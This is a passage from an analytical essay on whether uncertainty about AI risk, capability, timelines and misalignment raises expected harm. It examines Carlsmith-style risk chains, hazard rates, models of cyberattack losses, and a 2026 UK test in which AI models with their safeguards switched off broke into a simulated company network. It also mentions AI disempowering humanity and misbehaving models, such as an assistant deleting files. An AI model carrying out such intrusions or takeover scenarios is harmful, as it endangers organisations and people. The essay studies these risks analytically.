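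For example, one urn has 100 balls, ten of them black. A coin toss selects one of two other urns, which also have 100 balls each, one with a single black ball and the other with 19. A person who draws one ball has a 10% chance of getting a black one, whether they draw from the first urn or from the one selected by the coin toss.

This doesn't contradict the earlier result about thresholds, where a wider forecast of AI's abilities changed the average probability itself.

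### When experts disagree

Lewandowsky and colleagues extend their climate argument to disagreement among experts. Each expert's forecast of climate sensitivity implies a probability that warming will exceed some threshold. For three hypothetical experts, the probabilities of warming above 4 °C are about 8%, 5% and 32%.

To represent growing disagreement, they hold the average of the experts' probabilities at 20% and raise the standard deviation from about 6 to 16 percentage points. On their curves, this raises the share of experts who put the chance above 40% from 0.3% to 13%. They conclude that greater disagreement makes higher risks of crossing the threshold more likely.

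The share of experts who put the chance below 5% also rises, from under 0.1% to about 19%. A planner with no reason to trust one expert over another faces a 20% chance of crossing the threshold in every case. If crossing it does a fixed amount of harm, expected harm doesn't change either.

Lewandowsky and colleagues also used a survey of climate experts, one of whom was very confident that climate sensitivity is low. When they replaced some of the other experts with copies of this one, their measure of the likelihood of an intolerable risk usually rose. But if the confident expert gave the lowest chance of crossing the threshold, each copy lowers the group's average estimate of that chance. A planner who relied on their measure could therefore become more worried when several experts became more optimistic.

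Disagreement about the temperature itself can raise expected damage, because damage is convex in temperature. Suppose two experts both expect 3 °C of warming, each with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Expected damage on Annan's curve is then 2.84% of GDP. If one instead expects 2 °C and the other 4 °C, with the same standard deviations, a planner who trusts them equally has a combined forecast with the same mean but twice the variance, and expected damage rises to 3.12%.

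All of this assumes that the planner takes the plain average of the experts' probabilities. Another popular method converts each probability to odds and takes the geometric mean. *Average probabilities, not log odds* explains that this gives about 3.2% for experts who say 1% and 10%, while the plain average is 5.5%. For 1% and 19%, the geometric mean of the odds gives 4.6%, so disagreement around an average of 10% would seem to cut the risk by more than half.

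*Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends the plain average for someone who doesn't know which expert to trust. Suppose a bookmaker takes bets on 2,000 events, and for each one, one expert says 1% and another says 10%. If each expert is right about half the events, about 110 of them will happen, or 5.5%. A bookmaker who averaged the log odds would have priced the bets at 3.2% and planned for only 65 payouts. The case for averaging log odds is stronger when experts are making rough guesses from the same evidence and the truth probably lies between them.

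Some people also dislike unknown probabilities for their own sake, which economists call ambiguity aversion. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn has 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another has 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, even though they have no reason to think either colour is rarer in the second.

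An ambiguity-averse planner gives extra weight to the higher of the possible probabilities. One way to do this is to average the squares of the probabilities and take the square root. A certain 10% still counts as 10%, but an even chance of 1% or 19% counts as 13.5%. A planner who always assumes the worst would count it as 19%. Uncertainty about the probability makes the prospect worse for these planners, but this effect comes from their preferences rather than from the danger itself. It therefore can't support a conclusion meant to hold whatever people think about risk, which is what Lewandowsky and colleagues wanted.

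### Chains of conditions

Many estimates of AI risk come from multiplying the probabilities of several steps that must all happen. If the probabilities of two steps, p₁ and p₂, are themselves uncertain, the average chance that both happen is

E[p₁p₂] = E[p₁] × E[p₂] + Cov(p₁, p₂)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the two probabilities tend to be high together and zero if they are independent.

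Suppose an AI catastrophe requires two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, averaging 0.5. If the two probabilities are independent, the chance that both steps happen is 0.25, the same as if each probability were known to be 0.5. If the probabilities are either both 0.2 or both 0.8, the chance is the average of 0.04 and 0.64, or 0.34. They could match in this way if a single unknown fact, such as how hard it is to control an advanced AI, affects both steps. If one probability is always 0.2 when the other is 0.8, the chance is only 0.16.

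When either of two events could cause a catastrophe alone, correlation between their probabilities lowers the risk. With the same numbers, the chance that at least one happens is 75% if the probabilities are independent and 66% if they are high or low together. So before concluding that uncertainty raises or lowers the risk, a forecaster needs to know whether a catastrophe requires all the events or only one, as well as how uncertain each probability is.

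### "Dissolving" AI risk

In the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates argues that uncertainty about such a chain makes it likely that the risk from AI is low. The method comes from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilizations when reasonable estimates suggest there should be many. They argued that the average estimate of the number of civilizations can be large even if there is a good chance that there are none.

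Bates used a six-step chain that Joseph Carlsmith had proposed in 2021. Carlsmith had used it to estimate about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, and he later raised his estimate to about 10%. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions assumed that people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as humans.

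| Step, assuming the earlier ones happen | Everyone | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that still looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI gets inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
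| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |

*Average answers. The third step excludes deliberate misuse, because the survey was about AGI that gets out of control.*

Bates then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts, each by picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the answers together. Just over half of the forecasts were below 3%, and their geometric mean was about 1.6%.

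Most of the forecasts are low because a single low answer makes the product low. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer can't raise that, even if it is 100%. Bates concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world and that the actual risk is "almost an order of magnitude less than most experts think".

The first conclusion is about the typical forecast, but expected harm depends on the mean. About 5% of the artificial forecasts put the risk at 50% or higher. Those alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean, so it must be above the headline figure of 1.6%. It was about 9.6%. Bates acknowledges this large difference and warns against putting too much emphasis on 1.6%.

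A simplified chain shows how the two averages come apart. Each of its six steps has an average probability of 0.5.

| Probabilities of the six steps | Geometric mean of the risk | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each is 0.5 for certain | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Each is 0.2 or 0.8, independently | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| All are 0.2 or all are 0.8 | 0.4% | 13.1% |

If the steps are independent, uncertainty lowers the typical risk to a quarter of its former level but does not change the mean. If the steps are perfectly correlated, the mean is eight times as high. The chance of catastrophe is then x⁶ for a single uncertain x, and because this function is convex, uncertainty about x raises the mean (Jensen's inequality). The geometric mean is the same in the last two rows, so it does not show the effect of correlation.

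Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For example, if the easiest way to build AGI is to copy a human brain, AGI may be both more likely to arrive and easier to align. Picking each answer from a random respondent also removes any correlation between one person's answers. Someone who expects alignment to be hard, for instance, may also expect a misaligned AGI to be hard to stop.

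When a critic raised this problem, Bates instead multiplied each respondent's own six answers. The mean rose from about 9.6% to about 17.3%, while the geometric mean rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%. The comparison isn't exact because some respondents skipped questions. Part of the correlation may just reflect optimistic and pessimistic temperaments. But a planner who can't tell which respondent is right should average the results from each respondent's full set of answers, because combining one person's answer for the first step with another's for the fifth may not describe anyone's view.

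Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, awarded the essay a third prize of $25,000 in a contest for work that might change its views on AI. Schukraft (2023) notes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

Bates has better grounds for recommending more research into whether we live in a high-risk or low-risk world. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a precaution that costs 5 would prevent it. With a 10% risk, the precaution is worth buying, and the total cost is 5. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, and research can reveal which in time, the planner buys the precaution only in the second case. The expected cost is then the average of 1 and 5, which is 3. So a wide range of possible probabilities can be better than a known 10% risk if people can learn the true probability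 before they have to act.

### Risk per year

Someone who has to draw a ball every year cares about more than the average probability. The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance of a catastrophe within n years is

P = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

The Anthropic researcher's estimate of more than a 10% chance of extinction in ten years works out to slightly over 1% a year if the risk is constant. The next table compares a hazard rate of exactly 1% with even odds of 0% or 2%.

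| Period | 1% a year for certain | 0% or 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 years | 63.4% | 43.4% |
| 500 years | 99.3% | 50.0% |

*Chance of a catastrophe within the period.*

For any period longer than a year, the chance of catastrophe is a concave function of the yearly hazard rate, because a catastrophe that ends civilization can happen only once. Over a century, raising the rate from 0% to 1% adds 63 percentage points to that chance, while raising it from 1% to 2% adds only 23. A mean-preserving spread in the hazard rate, meaning more uncertainty around the same average, therefore makes survival more likely.

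Economists know the same result from discounting. Penn State's *Uncertainty Lowers the Discount Rate* compares present values at discount rates of 1%, 4% and 7%. Its figures match a payment of $1,000 due in 100 years, which is worth about $370 today at 1%, $20 at 4% and $1 at 7%. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the average present value is $185, more than nine times the value at 4%. Nearly all of that average comes from the low-rate case, just as most of the chance of surviving a century comes from the no-hazard case.

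This benefit of uncertainty depends on the hazard rate staying the same from year to year. If a new coin toss decided each year whether the risk was 0% or 2%, the chance of catastrophe over a century would be 63% again. Surviving the century requires surviving every year, which is more likely when the outcomes in different years are correlated. In Carlsmith's chain, correlation raises the risk because catastrophe happens only if every condition holds.

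If the yearly risk is constant but unknown, each safe year is also evidence that it is low. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%. After 50 safe years, the chance that it is 2% has dropped from 50% to 27%, and the average risk for the next year has dropped from 1% to about 0.5%. This would be a poor inference about AI, because 50 safe years with weak systems are little evidence about the first year with a much stronger one.

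The effect of uncertainty also depends on which average the forecaster holds fixed. Widening the range of possible yearly risks around an average of 1% lowers the estimated risk for the whole century, but widening the range of possible century-long risks around an average of 63% leaves that estimate unchanged.

### Arrival dates

Uncertainty about when dangerous AI will arrive can raise expected harm if people use the time before then to prepare. As an illustration, suppose that the chance of catastrophe when it arrives is

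risk = 0.5 × e^(−t/10)

where t is the number of years until then. The risk starts at 50% and falls as people do more safety work, but each additional year helps less than the one before. The numbers are invented, and the important assumption is the diminishing returns.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 41% if dangerous AI arrives in 2 years, 18% if it arrives in 10, and 8% if it arrives in 18. If it is equally likely to arrive in 2 years or 18, the average risk is 25%, which is higher than the 18% for a certain arrival in 10 years. Losing eight years of preparation raises the risk by about 23 percentage points, while gaining eight lowers it by only 10. The risk curve slopes downward but is convex, because it falls steeply at first and then levels off. The early arrival accounts for about five-sixths of the expected harm, so a planner who believed this curve would worry mostly about having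 too little time.

Preparation may not have diminishing returns, however. Suppose safety work takes 15 years to produce anything useful and then cuts the risk from 50% to 5%. If AI arrives in exactly 10 years, the work isn't finished and the risk is 50%. If it is equally likely to arrive in 2 or 18 years, the average risk is 27.5%. Uncertainty lowers the risk here because the work might be finished in time. So someone who argues that uncertain timelines make AI more dangerous needs evidence about how quickly safety research reduces the risk.

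In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander writes that for years people treated the difficulty of predicting AI's arrival as a reason not to worry, but that when nobody knows when something will happen, "sometimes the answer turns out to be 'soon'". This is a good reason not to assume a late date. The argument doesn't require a convex curve, and Alexander doesn't claim that uncertainty about the date raises the average risk.

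### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Alexander's essay replied to Tyler Cowen's post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), on the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He points out that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to.

Alexander tries several ways of turning this into an argument that AI is probably safe. One is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is about 1%. He counters this with the example of an enormous alien starship heading for Earth. Anyone could list dozens of harmless reasons for its visit, but a longer list wouldn't make the visit safer.

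Another way to estimate the probability is from past experience. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander counters that a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%. Choosing between these estimates requires an argument about which comparison fits AI better.

If these replies succeed, they show that uncertainty doesn't make us safe, but they don't show that it raises the expected harm. Alexander does say that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50%, which would raise the estimate of anyone who now says 5% but lower Yudkowsky's estimate of over 95%. The rule also has much the same problem as counting scenarios, because the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, extinction, a golden age and something in between can't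 each have a 50% chance.

Part of Cowen's case for going ahead with AI doesn't depend on AI being safe. He argues that the long period of stability most Americans have known is ending anyway, so people will face radical uncertainty with or without AI and might as well get something in return. If he is right that no stable alternative exists, uncertainty could raise expected harm whether AI development goes ahead or stops, and an opponent would have to show that it raises expected harm more if development goes ahead. Cowen also supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

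## Whether harm accelerates with AI capability

Whether harm accelerates as AI becomes more capable depends on the unit of capability. One such unit is task length, the number of hours a skilled person would need for the longest tasks a system can complete. Suppose, as an invented example, that the harm an AI system with given aims can do is the square root of its task length. A system that can handle 8-hour tasks can then do 2.83 units of harm.

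One forecaster measures capability in hours and replaces a definite forecast of 8 hours with even odds of 2 or 14. The average is still 8 hours, but expected harm falls from 2.83 to 2.58 because harm is concave in hours, meaning each extra hour adds less harm than the one before. Another forecaster measures capability in doublings and gives even odds to two doublings below 8 hours or two above, which means 2 hours or 32. The average number of doublings stays the same, but expected harm rises from 2.83 to 3.54. Harm is convex in doublings because each doubling multiplies it by 1.41 and so adds more than the one before.

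Jensen's inequality holds in both cases, but the forecasters disagree about whether to keep the average fixed in hours or in doublings. The 2-or-32 forecast averages 17 hours, so to someone who thinks in hours, it is more uncertain and also predicts a more capable system. The 2-or-14 forecast averages 5.3 hours when measured in doublings, so to someone who thinks in doublings, it predicts a weaker system.

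If H(h) is the harm at a task length of h hours, an extra hour adds harm at the rate H′(h), and an extra doubling adds harm in proportion to h × H′(h). Harm is convex in hours if H′(h) rises with h. It is convex in doublings if h × H′(h) rises with h, which is a much easier condition to meet because h itself is rising. The shape of the S-curve used earlier for losses with a ceiling, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), also depends on the unit. If x is the natural logarithm of h, the same curve in hours is h/(1 + h), which is concave throughout.

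Someone could measure capability by the harm it makes possible. Harm would then increase linearly with capability by definition, so uncertainty about capability would never change expected harm.

### Is any unit privileged?

Climate researchers rarely have to worry about this. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit stretches and shifts the scale evenly, so it doesn't change which forecasts have the same average or which way a damage curve bends. Switching from degrees to carbon dioxide concentration can change both, because warming rises roughly with the logarithm of the concentration. If each doubling of carbon dioxide warms the planet by 3 °C, Annan's quadratic curve is convex in the concentration only up to about 2.7 times the pre-industrial level, or 4.3 °C of warming. Researchers still have good reason to use degrees, because most of the damage comes from the warming and both forecasts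 and damage estimates come in degrees.

AI capability has no standard unit, unlike warming, which is measured in degrees. People measure capability by the length of the tasks a system can complete, by the computing power used to train it, or by the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many standard tests into one scale. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues described AI's abilities as "jagged", because leading systems did well on some difficult tasks but failed at simpler ones, such as counting the objects in an image. Two systems with the same overall score might therefore differ greatly in how well they can hack a network.

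The harm from AI is also hard to define. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that climate scientists work with defined observables such as temperature and sea level, but nobody can list all the ways advanced AI might go wrong. Without such a list, it is unclear what a damage function for AI should add up.

The best argument for preferring one unit of capability over others comes from forecasting. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of programming tasks AI agents could reliably complete had grown within a year from under 10 minutes to about half an hour, figures that are already out of date. Someone who extends a trend like this multiplies task length by a growth factor. If they are unsure of the growth rate, they may consider two doublings more than their central estimate as likely as two fewer. It then makes sense to hold the average number of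 doublings fixed. Under that assumption, a wider forecast raises expected harm even if harm grows only with the square root of task length.

But that is a reason for choosing a unit for the forecast, not evidence about how AI does harm. A forecaster with two complete forecasts doesn't need to choose a unit, because the expected harm of each is the same whichever unit measures capability. The unit does matter for general claims such as "more uncertainty about capability means more expected harm", which has no definite meaning until someone specifies which unit of capability to average.

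### Why harm might accelerate

One reason to expect harm to accelerate with AI capability, in any reasonable unit, is that the number of incidents and their average size multiply. Carpenter and colleagues borrow a model from insurance in which the total loss is the sum of the losses from a random number of incidents, each of a random size. The expected loss is the expected number of incidents times their average size, so if a more capable AI doubles both, the expected loss quadruples.

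Cyberattacks have more factors to multiply. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) calculate the yearly loss from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. If equal steps in capability raised every factor to 1.5 and then 2 times its original value, the loss would rise to 5.1 and then 16 times its original value.

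The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of each step, because in their model an attack fails if any necessary step fails. If an attack has ten steps, each with a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones have worked, the whole attack succeeds 2.8% of the time. At 80% per step it succeeds 10.7% of the time, and at 90%, 34.9%. An AI that fixes an attacker's last weak point can therefore do much more harm than a slightly less capable one.

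More capable systems may also get more authority. A system that can move money or change software across a whole company can do much more damage than one that only drafts emails. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed and only 22% applied access controls consistently. Choi acknowledges that the survey doesn't show that authority rises with capability. If it does, and companies also use better systems more widely, then the damage each system can do and the number of systems both rise, and the total possible damage is their product.

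### Dependence on AI

Harm may also accelerate because people lose the ability to correct AI's mistakes. Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, models people who let AI do their reasoning and so build up a "debt" of work that they couldn't reproduce or check themselves. Society's total debt, B, divided by its total unaided skill, K, gives a ratio Ω. The expected loss from a crisis, such as a widespread AI failure, is

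L = Π(Ω) × κ × E[max(0, zB − V(K))]

Here Π is the chance of a crisis, z is its intensity, V(K) is society's capacity to catch AI's errors, and κ converts uncorrected debt into a loss. Π also rises if a few AI systems dominate the market, because more people then depend on the same system and suffer the same failure.

A higher ratio makes a crisis both more likely and more severe, so expected loss is again the product of two rising factors. Meng's proposition is that expected loss is convex near a "fragility threshold". This is correct if the threshold is the point where debt begins to exceed society's capacity to catch errors, because losses start from zero there and then rise in both size and probability.

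Meng's appendix goes further and argues that the loss can be convex everywhere, but that part of the proof rests on a sign error in the second derivative of Π. A probability that approaches 100% has to flatten. For example, hold K, κ, z and V(K) at 1 and let Π be 1 − e^(−Ω). For any ratio above 1,

L = (1 − e^(−Ω))(Ω − 1), and L″ = e^(−Ω)(3 − Ω)

The curve is convex only up to a ratio of 3. Raising the ratio from 1 to 2 adds 0.86 to the expected loss, and raising it from 2 to 3 adds 1.04. After that, each step adds almost the same amount, so the curve is nearly straight.

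Even where the loss is convex, it is convex in the ratio of debt to skill, which is different from AI capability. In Meng's model, better AI leads people to delegate more of their thinking, up to 100% of it. AI quality has no direct effect on the chance of a crisis in the model, although in practice a better system might well fail less often. Harm could therefore accelerate with dependence but level off as AI improves.

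People in the model may also fail to notice the danger in time, because they judge the risk by how often crises have happened. In a simulation, their estimate starts at 30% and shrinks with every period without a crisis, while the true risk grows. After a crisis, workers under pressure to keep up their output may use even more AI to repair the damage. Both mechanisms are plausible, but Meng hasn't estimated them from data and calls the size of the effect an open question.

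### If failures only get postponed

If AI's capacity for harm grows over time, delaying a failure can make it worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further. Likewise, if a serious AI failure is bound to happen (they suggest one that kills at least 10,000 people), the system will be more powerful when it fails if a safety measure has postponed the failure. They conclude that, on these assumptions, safety measures do more harm than good.

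Their crucial premise is that people should expect a worse outcome if they expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails seriously. If a safety measure postpones failure in every scenario, the premise holds as long as harm rises with power, even if it doesn't accelerate.

But a safety measure might postpone some failures and bring others forward. Suppose harm equals the square of the AI's power when it first fails. Without the measure, the first failure is equally likely to come at a power of 1 or 5, so the expected power is 3 and the expected harm is 13. With the measure, the failure is certain to come at a power of 3.5, so the harm is 12.25. The measure raises the expected power at failure but lowers the expected harm, because it rules out a failure at a power of 5. Ranking such options by expected power is guaranteed to give the same order as ranking them by expected harm only if harm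 rises linearly with power. Accelerating harm therefore weakens the argument against safety measures that make failures more predictable.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety could improve faster than the danger grows, because safeguards depend on fallible people and devices, and because destruction doesn't require the increasingly precise control that near-perfect safety does. They argue that even if safeguards and dangers are evenly matched on average, safeguards will sometimes fall behind, and the later this happens, the more damage it will do.

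These are reasons to expect harm to keep rising, but not necessarily to accelerate. If safeguards always stop 99% of the potential damage, the remaining 1% accelerates only if the potential damage does. If there is a worst possible loss, the argument stops applying once AI is powerful enough to cause it.

### Better defences and saturation

Defenders' reactions to more capable AI can turn a linear damage curve into a concave one. Choi models a company that decides how many units of AI to use, α, and how much to spend on defence, d. Capability, θ, is the productive value of each unit. A breach costs λαθ, where λ measures how much damage breaches do at this company, and the chance of a breach is α/(α + d). Choi assumed for convenience that damage is linear in capability and didn't estimate the relationship.

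If λθ is above 1, it pays the company to defend itself, and its best choice of d reduces the chance of a breach to 1/√(λθ). The expected breach loss per unit of AI is then √(λθ). Adding the cost of defence gives a total burden per unit of

2√(λθ) − 1

Both are concave in capability. If capability quadruples, the damage from a breach also quadruples, but the expected breach loss per unit only doubles because the company spends more on defence. More generally, if damage grows as a power of capability, good defence halves the exponent, so the burden per unit accelerates only if damage grows faster than the square of capability.

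The company's total loss can follow a different pattern, because the company also changes how much AI it uses as AI improves. In Choi's model, the best number of units is θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), where μ measures how well the company has organised itself to use AI. The table sets λ and μ to 1.

| Capability (θ) | Units of AI used | Expected breach loss per unit | Total expected breach loss |
|---|---|---|---|
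| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 16 | 10 | 4 | 40 |

Suppose capability is equally likely to be 1 or 16, instead of 8.5 for certain, and the company learns which before it decides. The expected breach loss per unit falls from 2.9 to 2.5, but the expected total loss rises from 13.6 to 20.5. In this example, harm is concave in capability for each unit of AI but convex for the company as a whole.

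A company may use less AI when it stands to lose more from breaches. If λ and μ are both 4, the company uses two units of AI at a capability of 1, one unit at a capability of 4, and two again at a capability of 9. Its total expected breach loss is 4 at the first two levels and 12 at the third. Choi calls the initial fall in use a "deployment paradox". But a company has little reason to count the losses its breaches cause other people, so it may be less cautious than society needs.

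Harm can also level off on the attacker's side. Once an AI succeeds at every step of an attack, improving it further can't raise that attack's chance of success. Attackers also can't multiply their attempts indefinitely. In the estimates by Murray and colleagues, attempts per attacker were never the largest source of change, and the reasons given included a lack of infrastructure and the risk of attracting the police. Losses could still accelerate if AI enabled criminals to attack larger targets, but the estimates are mixed on whether it would. For ransomware, they show many more attackers going after small companies but hardly any more going after large ones. For sabotage, a highly capable AI attracts more attackers to large infrastructure sites, but successful attacks on large sites increase less than those on small ones.

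### Estimated losses from cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues tried to measure part of the curve relating AI capability to harm. They estimated yearly dollar losses from nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, at three levels of AI capability. At the baseline, AI gives attackers no real help. The middle level represents the best AI of October 2025, which could solve 55% of the 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench and 12.5% of the 40 real software vulnerabilities in BountyBench. At the highest level, AI can solve every task in both.

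Estimated losses rose from the baseline to the middle level in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest rise in amateur phishing, and rose again at the top level. In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, estimated losses first fell.

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates implied increases in total risk that were in some cases more than ten times as large as those from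 the simulated experts.

Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the initial falls. One is about AI itself. The simulated experts thought that the AI of 2025 might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other comes from the method. The baseline estimates often had a long upper tail, and the simulated experts tended to replace them with narrower, more symmetric ranges. For quantities, the method takes the mean to be

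(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value)/6

Suppose the most likely ransom is $2 million and the range is $1 million to $15 million. The mean is $4 million. If the top of the range falls to $3 million, the mean drops to $2 million, although the most likely ransom hasn't changed. Narrowing the range lowers the mean for the same reason that widening a long-tailed forecast around its mode raised it earlier. Some of the apparent fall in risk may therefore come from the narrower range and have nothing to do with AI.

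Three levels of capability can show whether losses rise, but usually not whether they accelerate, because that depends on how far apart the levels are, which varies by benchmark. Suppose, for illustration, that losses went from 1 to 2 to 4 and that the baseline counts as a score of zero. On Cybench, the loss would rise by 1 over the first 55 percentage points and by 2 over the remaining 45, so harm would accelerate and look convex. On BountyBench, it would rise by 1 over the first 12.5 points and by 2 over the remaining 87.5, so harm would rise more slowly at higher scores and look concave.

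The scenarios in which losses first fall and then rise are an exception. No straight or concave curve can pass through three points that go down and then up, in any unit that keeps the systems in the same order. If the falls were real, they would be evidence of convexity that doesn't depend on the unit. But this evidence is weak, because the falls are the part of the estimates most likely to be an artefact.

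The written reasons behind the estimates are more informative than the three points. They often describe attackers becoming much more dangerous once AI gets past a narrow bottleneck. For sabotage of large infrastructure, the simulated experts estimated that the AI of 2025 couldn't help much with sophisticated attacks, but that an AI able to solve every benchmark task probably could. Such a bottleneck would make harm rise steeply over some range of capability, but it wouldn't show what happens beyond that range.

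The estimates also leave out any new defences. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, but the omission may lead them to overstate the losses at the top level. They also didn't model rare and extremely costly attacks separately, though, which could make their averages too low. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

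### The hacking tests of December 2026

AI has since got past at least one bottleneck in a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models tried to break into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As recently as April, the institute had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed on a small, weakly defended simulated network.

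Zero Energy is a more realistic test than a set of puzzles. According to the institute's paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the test's designers reviewed the network's security and didn't plant a way in, so the models had to find their own. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra found one in all 12 of its attempts, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

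This is good evidence of a jump in ability, but the underlying improvement may be smaller than the results suggest. In the ten-step attack above, raising the chance of success at each step from 70% to 98% raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds from 3% to 82%, so steady progress on each step can look like a sudden leap. The test also can't show how harm changes above this level, because a model that succeeds every time can't score any higher.

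The test also didn't measure harm, since no real company lost anything. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that capability scores are inputs to a risk estimate and can't replace one. To estimate yearly losses from the test, an analyst would also need to know how many attackers can use such a model without its safeguards, which networks they would choose and how much each break-in would cost the victim. A price of $50 suggests that attackers could afford many attempts. But defenders can respond too. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says organisations must reassess their resilience now. If they strengthen their networks in time, harm could rise much less than capability.

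## Whether harm accelerates with misalignment

The harm from a capable AI system depends partly on its misalignment, the gap between what it pursues and what its designers or users want. Misalignment has no standard unit either, so the shape of the harm curve again depends on the measure used.

One measure of misalignment is the number of human values that the system's goal leaves out. Another is the error in its reward signal, the score that training teaches it to raise. Testers often use a simpler measure, the share of tasks in which a model misbehaves. These measures can give different results, because a system with a badly wrong reward signal may behave well while it is too weak to exploit the error.

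Harm also needs a scale, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes one with two reference points. Baseline value is what the future is worth to people if nobody deploys the AI. Orthogonal value is what the future would be worth to people if it had nothing to do with their preferences, as if an AI had rearranged the world for some other purpose. If we set harm to 0 at the baseline value and 1 at the orthogonal value, a robot that knocks over a vase does harm barely above 0, and an AI that undoes everything people have built does harm of 1.

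Let m be the degree of misalignment, with 0 meaning none. For each of four possible harm curves, the table shows how expected harm changes when m goes from a known value of 0.1 to an even chance of 0 or 0.2.

| Shape | Harm | m is 0.1 for certain | m is 0 or 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | m² | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Linear | m | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Concave | 1 − e^(−20m) | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Worst for a near miss | 0 at m = 0, 5 at m = 0.1, 1 from m = 0.2 upwards | 5 | 0.5 |

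On the concave curve, uncertainty cuts expected harm by more than two-fifths, because an error of 0.1 already does most of the possible harm.

### Misbehaviour at a steady rate

The linear curve fits a model that misbehaves at some rate and does the same damage each time. If an AI assistant deletes a customer's files in a fraction r of its jobs, a million jobs cause an average of 1,000,000 × r deletions. As with the probability of a catastrophe, more uncertainty about r doesn't change the expected number of deletions if the average of r stays the same.

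Harm stops being linear if failures happen together and make each other worse. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and the damage is the square of the number of copies that fail. If the copies fail independently, an average of ten fail each day and the expected damage is about 110. If either all of them fail on a given day or none do, the expected number of failures is still ten, but the expected damage is 10,000.

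So it matters whether a model's errors are consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, such as always picking the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that comes from answering differently each time. Hägele and colleagues ran several models at least 30 times on each task, including science questions, coding jobs and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Within one family of models, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy.

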